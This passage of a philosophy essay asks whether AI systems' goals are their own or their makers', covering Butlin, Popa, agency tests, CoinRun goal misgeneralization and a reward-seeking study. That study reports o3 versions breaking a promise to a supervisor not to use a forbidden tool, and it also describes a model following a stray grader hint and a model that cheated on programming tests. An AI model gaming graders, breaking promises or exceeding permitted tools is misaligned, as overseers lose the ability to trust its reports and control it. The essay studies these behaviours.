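4. What AlexNet lacks is sensitivity to where its outputs lead. Its outputs didn't affect its later inputs, so it couldn't learn to produce one output for the sake of what came next.
5. Reinforcement learning does teach a system to choose outputs for what they lead to.
6. So reinforcement learning produces agents, and supervised learning doesn't.

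Step 3 is plausible, since AlexNet resembles the coin tester. Step 4 has some odd results, though. Butlin says that systems that learn which of several slot machines pays best generally aren't agents, because pulling one handle doesn't change the situation the system faces next. But a person who tried the machines and settled on the best one would surely be trying to win.

Butlin also considers a mimic, a second network trained by supervised learning to copy the recorded behavior of a reinforcement learning system. He says the mimic isn't an agent, because the consequences of its outputs never affected its training. By the same reasoning, if the two networks ended up with the same weights, only one of them would have goals. Similarly, he thinks Swampman would not be an agent at first.

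So for Butlin, a system's history is part of what makes it have goals, and its makers' wishes don't take those goals away. On his view, a network has goals even if engineers set up every part of its training, and it keeps them after they freeze its weights so that it can no longer learn.

He doubts that we could do without history, because neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning before it acts, so a theory about present causes would struggle to tell them apart. But DQN, unlike AlexNet, estimates future reward and acts on those estimates. A supporter of the system-property theory could point to this present difference, and would then have to judge the mimic and the original alike if their weights were the same.

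In 2022 Butlin thought language models, the networks behind chatbots, weren't agents if they were trained only to predict the next word. Companies now also train these models with reinforcement learning. When a task takes many steps, such as repairing a program, each command the model gives changes its next input. A model trained on such tasks would seem to meet Butlin's conditions.

### Popa's argument that the goals are human

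In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa accepts that an AI system can pursue goals, set its own sub-goals and have a minimal kind of agency. Yet Popa holds that "the goal does not belong to the AI itself" but to the people who research, design and approve it.

Popa's main example is software that monitors a user's mental health. It learns to spot warning signs and overestimates the risk of self-harm when the evidence is unclear. Popa argues that to explain this caution, we need to know both how the software works and that its designers wanted people to seek help.

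The designers' wish helps explain how the software came to be cautious, but only as a cause. Popa compares AI systems with animals, which can have the goals of survival and reproduction even if they can't represent those goals. These goals also come from outside the animal, through natural selection. Popa could answer that designers have goals and natural selection doesn't, but would still need the exclusion premise to conclude that the software's goal is only the designers'.

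Popa also argues from responsibility. Suppose a toy robot learns to race around an apartment and injures a child. If we consider only what the robot learned, nobody seems responsible. Once we ask what its makers wanted, we can say they should have ruled out dangerous ways of entertaining children. This is a good reason to ask about the makers' goals, but it doesn't show that the robot has no goals, just as Ted's guilt didn't show that R2D3 did nothing.

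What the software is *for* may consist partly in its designers' goals. If it decides too early that a user has recovered, it has failed at the job they gave it. But the coin tester could also fail at its job, and it had no goal. Popa's argument is therefore stronger for functions and responsibility than for goals.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently. The definition does not mention the system's maker.

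In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can step left or right. The floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.3. Now swap the probabilities for the cheese and let the mouse learn about the change over many trials. If it starts to choose left, it is adapting, as an agent would. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if someone widened the pipe.

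The method can also separate goals from means. The mouse adapts to changes in the ice because the ice affects where it ends up. If it stops adapting once its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, then it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

According to Kenton and colleagues, whether a machine is an agent depends on whether we include the process that created it. If someone replaces a room's heater with a cooler, the thermostat will switch the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Likewise, Kenton and colleagues say that a network with frozen weights generally isn't an agent, but the reinforcement learning process that trained it is. Butlin counts the frozen network as an agent because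 of its training history.

This needn't mean that the machine's goals are its makers', even though Kenton and colleagues say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. A thermostat fails their test because it can't adapt, and an accidental copy would fail for the same reason. A machine that could adapt by itself would pass, whoever built it. Even with fixed weights, a language model can adapt its behaviour, for example by switching commands when it reads that two of them have swapped meanings.

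### Running past the coin

If a network's makers determine its goal, a network they reward for reaching a coin should try to reach the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin.

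The researchers trained a network on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps. In every level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the network on levels where the coin could be anywhere the player could reach. The network still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The network still picked up many coins, because they were often in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar experiment in which the trained network got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The trained network may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

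The network's behaviour could also be explained by saying that it wanted the coin but wrongly believed that coins were always at the end. We had a similar choice between a wrong goal and a false belief with the thermostat that holds 23 °C. In a test that helps distinguish these explanations, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, so that the player could walk through it. The network reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, leaving the place where every coin in its training had been. "Move right" fits this behaviour better than "get the coin" or "reach the wall".

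The network also had a part called the critic, which helped in training by estimating how much reward was coming. Its estimates were high at the end of a level whether or not a coin was there, and highest just before the wall. So the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, and the part that chose the moves had learned to go right, although the researchers had wanted neither.

When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the network became much better at going for the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and their network learned to go for coins anywhere. The researchers wanted the same thing in all these versions, but the networks behaved differently because their training levels were different, so the researchers' intentions can't be what fixed the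 goal.

Someone who thinks goals depend on history could still say that the first network's goal was the coin. Butlin ties a system's goals to the kind of feedback its learning promotes, and here that was the reward for reaching coins. Running past a coin would then be a mistake, as it may be for a frog to snap at a lead pellet. But even on this view, the goal depends on what the training rewarded, which can differ from what anybody wanted. If a programmer had mistyped a line and rewarded the player for touching monsters, the training would have promoted that.

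A wrong goal can be hard to tell from incompetence. Langosco and colleagues tested a measure of the difference on simulated paths through a grid. The measure weighs the explanation that the system was heading for some square against the explanation that it was responding in a fixed way to whatever was in front of it. For paths that led to the place where the target used to be, the estimated probability of a goal was over 99.9%. For a system that mostly wandered at random when it started somewhere new, it was about 7%. The measure works partly because it allows only simple goals, such as reaching a certain square. McGregor and colleagues proved that without such a limit, even a rock's behaviour is the best way to achieve some goal.

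### Pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, an automated grader often decides which answers earn a reward, and a language model could learn to aim at the reward itself. Such a model will behave like one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the request indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

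A single answer like that doesn't tell us much, and a capable model may suspect a test if someone simply tells it what the grader likes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what the models believed by training them further on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For example, to see whose taste in quotation marks a model follows when it writes a program, they would:

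1. Make two copies of the model.
2. Train one copy on documents in which the grader prefers single quotation marks and users prefer double ones.
3. Train the other copy on documents with those preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use single quotation marks.

If the first copy uses them much more often, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'. The documents give the grader and the users different preferences because a model given only the grader's preferences might treat them as the users' preferences too.

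The researchers also tested honesty, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish its task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks at all costs and company leaders who demanded honesty. The other set reversed this. The models broke their promise at these rates, in about 300 trials for each figure:

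| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in the training run, the model's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted, even when it believed the company's leaders wanted the opposite. The grader's influence on the model's programming style also grew during the run, while the relative influence of other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed little.

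To check the method, Højmark and colleagues used it on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks, a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They also tried it on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests during training by Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. For one choice of style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original model and 86 for the cheating one.

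The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Still, the early and late versions differ greatly, which is hard to explain if the developers' intentions determined a model's goals.

The method doesn't settle exactly what the goal is, either. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake or seek it to avoid being changed, and Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both. Kenton and colleagues' test for separating goals from means suggests checking whether the model still follows the grader when approval no longer affects anything else. The goal may also vary with the situation. Højmark and colleagues measure a model's behavior on a certain range of tasks, and a model that tries to please graders when writing programs may not do so in ordinary conversation.

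Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal activity in its model Claude Fable 5 that represented the grader. When Anthropic's researchers pushed against this activity, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. Behaviour alone couldn't provide this kind of evidence for the thermostat. An accidental copy of the network would contain the same activity.

Searle could accept all these results and still deny that the network has a goal. In one trial, the late version of o3 described its promise as "explicit deception" before breaking it, but on Searle's view those words have only derived intentionality. The experiments measured how behaviour changes with training and with beliefs about graders. An unconscious system's behaviour could change in the same ways, so the results don't establish the link to consciousness that Searle requires.
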